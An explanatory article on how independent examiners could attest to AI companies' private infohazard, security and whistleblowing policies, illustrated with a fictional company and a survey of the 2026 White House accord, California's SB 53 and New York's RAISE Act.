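# Attestation of AI companies' confidential safety policies

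## What is an attestation, and what would it have to show here?

In an attestation, an independent examiner evaluates a subject against stated criteria and reports a conclusion for other people to rely on. The subject is often financial, but examiners also report on whether a company's controls over its computer systems work, whether a plant has the capacity its owner claims, or whether an organisation obeys a particular law.

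Companies that build the most capable AI models keep some of their safety policies private, including rules for handling research findings that could help someone cause mass harm, security rules, and procedures for staff who suspect that the company has broken its own safety commitments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publication alone is not enough for outsiders to judge these companies' safety claims reliably, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. In an attestation, an examiner instead reads the policy in confidence, tests whether the company follows it, and publishes a conclusion while the policy stays private. Under a voluntary accord with the White House, six companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors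 to ‘monitor model safety’*).

### A fictional company and an outsider

Larkfield is a fictional company that trains large AI models. It says on its website that it has an infohazard policy, a security policy and a noncompliance reporting policy, and that its staff follow all three, but it keeps the text of these policies internal.

An infohazard is information that could help someone cause harm. Under Larkfield's infohazard policy, a researcher who makes a dangerous finding must keep it within the team until two reviewers, one from outside the team, agree on who may see it. The security policy lets only named employees access the model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) and requires the security team to recheck the list every quarter. The noncompliance policy lets any employee report a suspected breach to a compliance officer without going through a manager, and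 requires the officer to answer within ten working days.

Nadia Brandt knows none of this. She advises a public health agency that is thinking of using Larkfield's model on its outbreak data, and she has to tell the agency whether to trust what the company says about itself. She can read Larkfield's website and, if the company commissions an attestation, a published report of a few pages.

Many people are in Brandt's position. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes an information gap between the staff who carry out a company's safety framework, its overall plan for managing catastrophic risks, and nearly everybody else. Those who lack the information include customers, governments, the public and rival AI companies, but also senior managers, board members and employees on unrelated projects. Rivals have a particular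 interest because some companies define the risk they will accept relative to what their competitors have already released.

### Parties, subject, criteria and evidence

The main international standard for attestations outside historical financial accounts is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). American accountants have their own attestation standards, and draft revisions to them came out in February 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*.

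Under the international standard, every engagement has at least three parties. Larkfield is the responsible party because it is accountable for what is being examined. The examiner is the practitioner, and Brandt is one of the intended users. Larkfield may also use the report, but it cannot be the only intended user. The examiner alone is responsible for the conclusion, even when relying on hired specialists. This would matter at Larkfield because an accountant would probably need a biologist's help to tell a dangerous result from a harmless one.

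Strictly speaking, accountants use "attestation" only when someone other than the examiner makes the first measurement. Larkfield would check its own conduct against the policy and sign a statement of the result, which the examiner would then test. *Definitions of Terms*, the glossary to the American standards, calls this statement an "assertion". If the examiner makes the first measurement, the international term is "direct engagement", but Brandt depends on the examiner's work in both cases.

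The subject of an attestation has to be something identifiable that an examiner can measure consistently. An examiner could attest to what Larkfield's staff did with dangerous findings between January and December, but probably not to whether Larkfield is a responsible company, at least until someone breaks that question into parts.

Criteria are the benchmarks for the measurement, and the choice of criteria can decide the result. In the IAASB's example, one firm might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, and another by repeat purchases in the following three months. The same firm could do well on one measure and badly on the other. For Larkfield, the obvious criterion is the policy itself, and the standard allows a company's internal code of conduct to be used as criteria. Under the standard, though, the intended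 users should also have access to the criteria, which is awkward when the policy is meant to stay private.

The examiner then needs enough evidence of good enough quality, and a large amount of weak evidence may not be sufficient. Direct observation is usually more reliable than staff's answers to questions, and a record written at the time is usually more reliable than a later recollection. An examiner of the infohazard policy could therefore interview the reviewers, but would do better to pull the files on a sample of findings, look for both sign-offs, and compare their dates with the date each finding first left the team. Examiners would call a missing second sign-off an exception, their term for an instance where a control did not work as described.

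Evidence about a whole year is harder to gather than evidence about a single day, and it also goes out of date. A conclusion about a process usually covers only the period examined, and the examiner gives no view on whether the process will keep working afterwards. If Brandt reads a report in May on the previous calendar year, she has no assurance about the months since December.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

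Examiners give conclusions at two standard levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the examiner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states a positive opinion, for example that Larkfield complied in all material respects with its infohazard policy. An error or omission is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people using the report. With limited assurance, the examiner does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and words the conclusion negatively, for example that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that Larkfield failed to comply.

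The gap between limited and reasonable assurance can be wide, and limited assurance covers a range. At the low end, it adds only slightly more confidence than the IAASB would call inconsequential, and at the high end it falls just short of reasonable assurance. Some limited engagements rely mainly on interviews and checks that the figures look plausible, while others include a good deal of testing. Brandt can therefore learn very little from the label alone and needs the list of what the examiner did.

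Neither strength of assurance has a percentage attached to it. The standard splits the risk of a wrong conclusion into three parts: how prone the subject is to misstatement, how likely the company's controls are to miss a misstatement, and how likely the examiner's procedures are to miss it too. In an attestation, the examiner directly influences only the last of these. The standard treats weighing the three as a matter of professional judgement, not precise measurement.

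Two rules protect the reader. If the company withholds evidence the examiner needs, the examiner may not issue a clean conclusion, whether the engagement is for reasonable or limited assurance. The parties also may not relabel a reasonable assurance engagement as a limited one merely because the evidence for the stronger conclusion could not be found.

Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty. Examiners test samples, and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. They may also accept records as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise. That is sensible for most subjects, but a company could exploit it by backdating its sign-offs. Brundage and colleagues address this weakness with a separate scale for AI companies, which has four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. The auditor can rule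 out material deception by the company only at the highest level. They put the best current practice in AI at the first level and regard the top two as not yet feasible. For now, Brandt should therefore treat a favourable report more as evidence about honest mistakes than as protection against deception.

### Certificates, model tests and machines that attest

Of the practices that share the name or do a similar job, certification is the closest. ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for checking whether things meet requirements, defines attestation as issuing a statement that fulfilment of specified requirements "has been demonstrated" (quoted in Gaia-X's *Attestation*). A company can issue such a statement about itself, which the vocabulary calls a declaration. Certification is attestation in this broad sense by a third party, as explained in *What is certification?* (2021) by the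 IAF, a former international forum for the bodies that accredit certifiers. A certificate carries no legal guarantee by itself.

In practice, certificates and attestations differ in their benchmark. A certificate usually shows that an organisation meets a general standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security management. ISO publishes its standards but leaves certification to external bodies. An accountant's attestation can instead use the company's own policy as the benchmark and report on how staff followed it over a year. Homewood and colleagues note that Anthropic already holds an ISO 27001 certificate. If Larkfield held a similar one, Brandt would learn something about its security but almost nothing about how its compliance officer treats a worried employee.

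Model evaluation instead tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves, for instance by asking it for help with a weapon. Brundage and colleagues warn that even rigorous tests cannot settle every safety claim on their own, because risk also comes from computing hardware and from how a company governs itself, and a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. Larkfield's model could refuse every dangerous request in the evaluator's set in the same week that a Larkfield researcher emailed a dangerous finding to forty colleagues.

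Computer engineers use "attestation" for a machine's proof of what software it is running. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, describes three roles in its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. One machine produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and another party uses the appraisal to decide whether to deal with the machine. For example, a bank's system might refuse to transact with a computer that has not been shown to be in a good state. *SEAT Use Cases* (2026), an IETF working draft, says the evidence can cover firmware, operating system, application code and security settings. The three roles resemble those in an accountant's attestation, but the evidence consists of measurements of a machine. Such evidence could help show that a Larkfield server runs a particular access-control program, but not that two reviewers read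 a memo before they signed it off.

### Four claims about one policy

Larkfield states on its website that it "has and follows" an infohazard policy, which a reader can take to mean any of four things. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the danger can remain even if the claim is true.

| Claim | What would support it at Larkfield | How it can be true and the danger remain |
|---|---|---|
| The policy exists | A dated text with management's approval | Nobody outside the legal team has opened it |
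| The policy is adequate | An expert's judgement that the two-reviewer rule, if followed, would keep dangerous findings from spreading | Staff ignore the rule |
| The controls are in place | Appointed reviewers, a working register, researchers who know where to send a finding | Reviewers skip the check when a deadline is near |
| The controls worked over a period | Both sign-offs, in time, on the sampled findings from January to December | The rule is too weak to matter |

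The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, similarly separates a control's design from its implementation and its operation. GAO's *Deficiencies in Design, Implementation, or Operating Effectiveness* gives the example of an agency that has to estimate costs. The design is deficient if the agency has no documented method, or has one that leaves out the analysis of uncertainty. The implementation is deficient if the agency has a policy but never tells the offices that should apply it. The operation is deficient if those offices know the policy but lack staff trained to do the analysis.

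Testing operation means checking whether staff applied the control as designed and at the relevant times, how consistently they applied it, and who carried it out or by what means. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards* call for separate evaluations if an organisation used substantially different controls at different times in the period. If Larkfield rewrote its infohazard policy in June, for example, a single verdict for the year could combine results from two different sets of controls.

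GAO also holds that a control cannot operate effectively unless its design is effective. By that rule, a finding that a control operates effectively should imply that its design is effective too. But whether a design is effective depends on its objective, which somebody has to choose. If Larkfield's stated objective is that two people sign every form, a form with two signature boxes meets it. Brandt is concerned with whether dangerous findings stay contained, and a design can meet Larkfield's objective without doing anything to contain them.

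Suppose, as an extreme case, that Larkfield's entire infohazard policy were one line: "Researchers will log the date of every dangerous finding." The examiner traces sixty findings from the laboratory notebooks to dates in the log and finds no exceptions. The report gives reasonable assurance that Larkfield complied with its infohazard policy throughout the year. The report is correct, even though any employee could have sent any of the sixty findings to anyone without breaking the policy.

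The professional rules offer some defence. The IAASB does not accept vague descriptions of expectations as criteria, so a policy telling staff to "act responsibly" should fail at the outset. The one-line policy is not vague, but the standard also requires criteria to be relevant and complete. A conscientious examiner would object that the policy is irrelevant to the reader's decision or leaves out what the reader most needs. That objection depends on the examiner's judgement about a text that Brandt will never see.

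Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its own safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are enough for the risks. Their proposal covers only compliance, but it still has uses. They cite research in which employees improved their performance when they expected an audit, and note that staff may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. They concede that an inaccurate review could create a false sense of security.

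This division of labour is reasonable for a published framework. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, and anyone can read those texts, judge whether the rules are strong enough, and rely on the reviewer only to check what the company does out of public view. Brandt can't read Larkfield's three policies, so she also needs someone with access to judge whether they are adequate, or a public benchmark that can stand in for that judgement. If the examiner confirms that the security policy's text meets a public standard she can read, she could reasonably put more weight on a compliance finding about that policy than on the same finding about an infohazard policy that Larkfield wrote for itself.

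## Which safety policies do AI companies keep private, and are the reasons good?

Larkfield publishes none of its three policies. Most real AI companies publish more, which leaves less for an outside examiner to vouch for.

The leading companies publish their safety frameworks, including the model abilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards they plan in response. Meta and xAI were among those that had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Californian and EU law also require some disclosure and whistleblower protection. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises these requirements.

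The table shows what five of these companies had published. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, checked the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks in June 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its own framework as current on 2 December. The last column draws mainly on *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns.

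| Company | Safety framework | Policy for staff who report concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Public for breaches of the framework only |
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | Public |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Not public as of January 2026 |
| Meta | Public by December 2025 | Not public as of January 2026 |
| xAI | Public by December 2025 | Not public as of January 2026 |

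Companies have said more about why they redact parts of their safety reports than about why they keep whole policies private. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an open-ended list of grounds for redacting the company's risk reports: legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, though often only in very general terms. According to Samadi, OpenAI's framework lets the company redact or summarise test results and safeguards to protect intellectual property or safety.

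The same interests apply to internal policies. Publishing a passage might help an attacker or a competitor, or reveal a dangerous finding, and an outsider could accept any of these as a reason to withhold it. But publishing it might also only expose the company to criticism. Neither company lists criticism as a reason for redaction, but a reader who sees only a blacked-out paragraph can't rule out that it was the reason.

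### Infohazard review

In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. An infohazard policy requires researchers to recognise when a result might be dangerous and stop sharing it. A reviewer then weighs how much the result would help someone with bad intentions against how much it would help defenders and other researchers, and checks how much of it is already public. The reviewer then decides whether to share it with only the original team, the whole company, a few outside specialists or everyone. A careful policy also sets a date for reconsidering the decision, since a result becomes less sensitive once others have published it.

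Two of the best-known public examples come from small organisations. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, announced that it would keep its research internal by default and release a result only after an explicit decision, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. In 2022 Conjecture, a London AI company, published a policy under which staff label every project secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, and only chosen groups may know about a private one. Staff who are unsure ask the project leader or an appointed coordinator.

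Neither text revealed a dangerous finding, because a rule about who may see a finding doesn't contain the finding. This is good evidence that a company can publish the outline of its procedure, but weaker evidence that it can publish the detailed rules a large company might need for its biologists. Suppose Larkfield's policy had an annex listing the kinds of result that need the strictest review, with worked examples. Readers would learn which lines of research Larkfield's experts think most likely to produce a weapon. Larkfield would be right to keep the annex private, because drawing attention to an idea can be dangerous even if the idea is already in the literature (Bostrom called this an attention hazard).

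Anthropic will face this problem if it carries out its plans. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, it intends to identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and share them with policymakers. The public commitment doesn't include a procedure for deciding who else may see that work. Anthropic does give employees different levels of access to information, distinguishing staff with regular clearance from others.

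Commercial reasons for secrecy are harder to separate from safety reasons. Conjecture was mainly worried about findings that would speed up the development of powerful AI, which would also be valuable to rivals. Outsiders know about Google DeepMind's publication review largely from the press. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had tightened its vetting of research papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Current and former staff told the newspaper that the company was especially reluctant to release work that competitors could exploit, or that made its Gemini model look bad beside other models.

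A company has no general duty to give its research to rivals, and it can legitimately embargo a paper for commercial reasons if it says that is why. But if the same reviewers can block a paper because it is dangerous, valuable or embarrassing, and record only that they blocked it, outsiders may suspect that safety is being used as a cover for the other reasons. Larkfield could address that suspicion by publishing who sits on the review, whether commercial managers have a vote, and whether reviewers must record which reason they relied on. The case for keeping those rules private is weak, because publishing them would not reveal any research findings.

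### Security

A security policy covers who may access the model weights and other sensitive assets, how staff get approval, what the company logs, and how it looks for and responds to intruders. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers to adapt, includes encryption of the weights, limits on unmonitored access by staff, and measures against insider threats. For models that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on their own, the template also calls for security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights, the third of five levels on a scale from RAND, an American research institute.

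A protection level is a claim about which attackers the company expects to stop. The configuration is how it stops them, including which machines hold the weights, which events set off an alarm, and who can approve access at night. Brandt needs to know the protection level, but the configuration would be much more useful to a thief.

Anthropic has published a good deal about the level of security it intends and the general nature of its controls. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) keeps an October 2024 list of the security measures it planned for ASL-3, its name for a stricter set of safeguards. The list has seventeen headings, from software patching to sweeps of its offices for listening devices. To access the model weights, an employee would need a hardware device, a justification and another employee's approval. Access would be temporary and limited to the permissions the job required.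 Anthropic said it kept the description general to avoid weakening its defences.

One item on the list involves decoys, including fake model weights, that would expose an intruder who touched them. Revealing that decoys exist does the company little harm and may even help, since a thief would then have reason to doubt every file. But the decoys would be useless if the company revealed which files are fake.

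Anthropic has also published a limit on its protection. In May 2025 it changed a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Publishing this might prompt a foreign intelligence service to try recruiting an employee, but such a service would almost certainly consider that anyway. The footnote is valuable to everyone else, because a customer who read only that Anthropic met the standard could easily assume that it covered a skilled employee acting alone.

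In its current framework, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to publish updates in its risk reports. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a subsection on model weight security. For more dangerous models, the company recommends that the industry reach roughly the fourth RAND level, but says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Outsiders can therefore learn a fair amount about Anthropic's aims. But the 2024 list was explicitly non-binding, and they can't tell from a list of plans which controls worked last month.

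Keeping a company's network configuration secret gives IT staff time to find mistakes before attackers do. A network has thousands of settings, some of which are probably wrong on any given day, and a map of them saves an attacker weeks of searching. One argument against secrecy comes from the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By analogy, a company's defences should hold even if someone reads its policy, but the analogy is limited because a network is much messier than a cipher.

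Secrecy delays the strongest attackers less. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and a determined spy agency could obtain a document with that many readers. Configuration details can be shared with fewer people, which is another reason to keep them in a separate document from the general policy.

Competition is a poor reason for secrecy here. Anthropic said it hoped its list would be useful to other organisations building similar systems, and a rival that secures its weights better makes everyone safer. Outsiders can notice when a company lowers its protection level, so the level is the part of a security policy most likely to bring criticism, and therefore the part they most need to see.

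### Noncompliance reporting

A reporting policy has to settle who may report what and to whom, how the company investigates, and how it protects the person who reported from retaliation. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the fullest public example, lets anyone working for the company take suspected misconduct to a manager, the compliance team, human resources, the legal team or an anonymous hotline, among others. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether someone broke a law or a policy. The investigator then discusses the result and any discipline with the appropriate manager. The person who reported hears back within 30 days, barring exceptional circumstances. In some cases, including those involving retaliation,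 the company may check on that person again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

OpenAI handles concerns about AI safety differently. The compliance team and relevant experts ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can pass the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee. OpenAI says the process is meant to help it make the best safety decisions by giving staff additional ways to raise concerns, and that it is not "a formal investigation".

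That may be enough for a disputed judgement, but OpenAI's list of safety concerns also includes noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, its published safety framework. Intentional violations of a safety policy count as misconduct, so accidental ones seem to get the lighter review, even though they could do just as much harm. Outsiders can notice this and ask OpenAI about it only because the text is public.

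OpenAI first published a reporting policy in October 2024. The Information reported that the company had got into trouble that May over a rule requiring departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned. The policy was still the only public one of its kind in July 2025, when the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) launched a campaign asking the other leading AI companies to publish theirs. One company, which The Information did not name, replied with a cease-and-desist letter.

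Anthropic was more receptive. It told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it planned to share more soon, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). By late January 2026, Anthropic had published a policy on breaches of its safety framework. AIWI noted that this policy doesn't cover other misconduct or every violation of law, which the company handles under policies it had not yet published.

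In its framework, Anthropic promises to let staff report anonymously and to offer more than one recipient, including an executive who doesn't report to the officer in charge of the framework. If the report concerns that officer, at least one recipient must sit on the board. The company also promises to investigate promptly, keep a record of each report and update the board every quarter. If it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board and "may" tell the public. Anthropic revised the detailed policy in February 2026 to add a way for employees to ask informally about a possible breach, and posted the new version in March.

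AIWI's central argument, made on its campaign page *AI Companies*, is that these policies contain procedures and legal guarantees but no trade secrets, so there is nothing in them worth hiding. It points to ASML, Heineken and other large companies that publish theirs, and cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

AIWI's argument is sound, even though it is a campaign group that wants this conclusion. Publishing a reporting procedure reveals no dangerous findings and gives rivals nothing important to copy. It might help a wrongdoer predict how an investigation will unfold, but that person already works for the company and can read the policy on the internal network, so hiding it from the public doesn't keep it from them.

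Secrecy also hurts honest employees. In an anonymous AIWI survey, one said of their company's whistleblowing procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Employees can read a public policy without colleagues noticing, and candidates can read it before they take the job.

Companies have a reasonable case for keeping these policies private, because a published promise can be used against them in court or in the press, and lawyers who expect hostile readers may make the text vaguer for the staff who depend on it. OpenAI's experience so far suggests the opposite. Its policy grew from three pages to thirteen after publication. AIWI had sent the company thirteen recommendations on the first version, and it judged that the second addressed eight of them at least in part. OpenAI said it had already begun the revision when the recommendations arrived, so AIWI's influence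 is uncertain. Critics had objected to the influence of the company's own lawyers, and the new version gives the central role to the compliance team. It still has no appeal procedure and doesn't commit OpenAI to reporting regularly on how well the system works.

A well-written policy can also fail in practice. In October 2026, AIWI's founder argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) that the latest firings at OpenAI had exposed the danger of leaving companies to police themselves. Nine months earlier, AIWI had described OpenAI's public policy as the most comprehensive of any leading AI company.

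Files on individual whistleblowing cases need to stay secret because they can identify the person who reported. AIWI asks companies to publish totals instead, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and the share of reporters who later left. It warns that a low number of reports isn't necessarily good news. In a small company, even totals could identify someone. An examiner who reads the files in confidence could check whether the company answered on time and what happened to the people who reported. Companies should therefore publish the text of their whistleblowing policies and use attestation for the cases.

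### Would a summary be enough?

Infohazard and security policies each contain material that a company should keep private, so the realistic alternative to full secrecy is to publish a summary. Anthropic treats one of its own risk reports as "significantly redacted" if someone who reads only the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. Larkfield could apply the same test to its summaries.

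For the infohazard policy, Larkfield could publish the two-reviewer rule, the time limit for a decision, and the name of the office that can overrule the reviewers. For the security policy, it could state which attackers it aims to stop and which it doesn't, roughly how many people have access to the model weights, and how often the security team reviews the list of those people. Knowing how many people have access might help an attacker a little, but knowing their names would help far more.

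Brandt could learn a lot from two such pages. She might decide that the two-reviewer rule is sensible, or that a company which excludes malicious employees from its security claims shouldn't hold her agency's outbreak data. But she couldn't tell whether the private annex leaves out a whole class of dangerous findings, or whether the summary is faithful to the full policy. If the full infohazard policy lets the chief executive waive the second review before a product launch, Larkfield could leave that clause out of the summary without making any sentence on its website false, and only someone who had read both documents would know.

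## What must companies publish, and what must outsiders check?

The AI safety laws now in force in California and the European Union mainly require companies to publish some documents and give others to officials in confidence. Neither law requires an independent examiner to compare a company's public summaries with its internal policies. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, and six companies have pledged to hire auditors sooner under a voluntary accord with the White House.

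### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI, on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they were the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang), along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. The text is two pages long and commits each company to four layers of controls and audits, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail:

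1. Internal controls monitor the abilities and alignment of the company's models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also ensure that the models do not hack into other systems or use them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls operate as intended.
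4. An independent board committee oversees this work. The staff in charge of the controls report to it, as do both sets of auditors, and it makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The external auditor would therefore test operating effectiveness, but the accord doesn't ask for a judgement on adequacy.

The controls also concern how models behave. An auditor at Larkfield would check whether the company monitors its model for the ability to help make a biological weapon. But Webindia123's account doesn't cover what researchers do with a dangerous finding, who can copy the model weights, or how a worried employee reports a breach. Larkfield's policies on these three matters could all fall outside the audit, although a thorough auditor might ask for the security policy anyway.

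The auditor reports to the board committee, and the account mentions no duty to publish the auditor's conclusion. Brandt might therefore learn only that Larkfield had hired an auditor, although the signatories say the four layers will give customers and the public confidence.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported the next day that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. The signatories acknowledged that turning the commitments into law may eventually make sense.

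The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The statement lists SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI.

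Stan points out that the companies have no deadline for a finished audit. Faisal (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that no one has defined the "critical areas" the controls should monitor, and that a company that misses a date faces no clear penalty. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), whose firm sells AI assurance, sees a loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors.

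The deadlines are also in an awkward order. A company can hire its auditor a month before it has written its minimum standards, so the auditor may have no criteria to apply in January. Hiring the auditor early could still help if the auditor objects to vague standards while they are easy to change.

In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others accepted a voluntary framework for federal government reviews of frontier models, the most capable ones. The administration doesn't plan to publish the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't look up what a federal review of a model involved. In October, Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force has also told AI companies to report incidents.

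### California: publication without an audit

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, places its strictest duties on any "large frontier developer". This means a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Suppose Larkfield passes both thresholds.

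Larkfield must then publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased model weights, manages risks from using its models internally, and makes sure staff carry all this out. SB 53 sets the topics but mostly lets the company choose its approach to them. One topic is the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but the law doesn't require Larkfield to hire any.

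When Larkfield releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. Brandt could learn from this that an outside evaluator had spent time with the model, but Larkfield doesn't have to report separately whether the evaluator agreed with the company's conclusions.

Larkfield may redact these documents only where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full text for five years. Keeping the text would help the state's Attorney General check a redaction during a lawsuit, but SB 53 doesn't provide for routine checks. The rule also covers only documents that the company has to publish, so Larkfield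 can withhold its entire infohazard policy without explaining why.

A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The money may matter less than the publicity, but the rule makes a company's safety promises legally binding.

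It also gives companies a reason to keep the framework vague and put the details in internal policies. Suppose Larkfield states in its framework that it "regularly reviews" who can access the model weights, while its internal security policy requires a review every quarter. If the security team skips a quarter, it has broken the policy but perhaps not the framework. An attestation of the internal policy would catch this lapse, which a lawsuit under SB 53 might not.

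SB 53 also forbids companies to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. This ban could cover Larkfield's claim that its staff follow all three policies, at least where the policies deal with those risks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A favourable attestation would probably help Larkfield show that its claim was reasonable, so the company has a legal motive to commission one, though no law requires it to.

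Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can't obtain these documents through a public records request. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report with anonymised, combined details of incidents.

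*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on SB 53, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the power to verify their claims. So far, the approach relies far more on trust than on verification. Officials receive companies' summaries, incident reports and staff complaints, and they can sue, but SB 53 gives them no programme of inspections. The report says California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. It also says the state still has to decide how detailed safety frameworks should be. More detailed frameworks would leave companies less room to move the important rules into private policies.

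### Staff who report problems in California

SB 53 requires more for noncompliance reporting than for the other two policies. A large developer must give certain employees a way to report anonymously, update them every month on its investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. Larkfield's promise to answer within ten working days would not satisfy these rules by itself.

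The anonymous channel is only for staff whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can use it to report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. A Larkfield biologist who saw a colleague skip the second sign-off on a dangerous finding might not be able to use it, because the biologist's job may have nothing to do with such incidents and breaking an unpublished infohazard policy isn't in itself a violation of SB 53. Employees who can't use the channel still have their rights under California's general whistleblower law.

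Employers also may not retaliate. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. In *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections*, Luskin (2025) still called the law a step forward because it recognises that staff need a secure channel.

Developers must tell the employees covered by these rules about their rights, but they don't have to publish the reporting procedure or let an outsider test it. In practice, the main test may come only after an employee has suffered retaliation and is willing to sue.

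### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the law into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

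New York's original RAISE Act would have given one outsider, the state's Attorney General, an express right to read the parts of a safety protocol that a company had redacted from the public version. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that under the final version, developers instead send their safety reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

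New York is stricter than California in other ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and the new office can issue regulations and charge developers fees to fund its work, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Those regulations could specify how much detail a safety plan needs. But New York, like California, doesn't require an audit.

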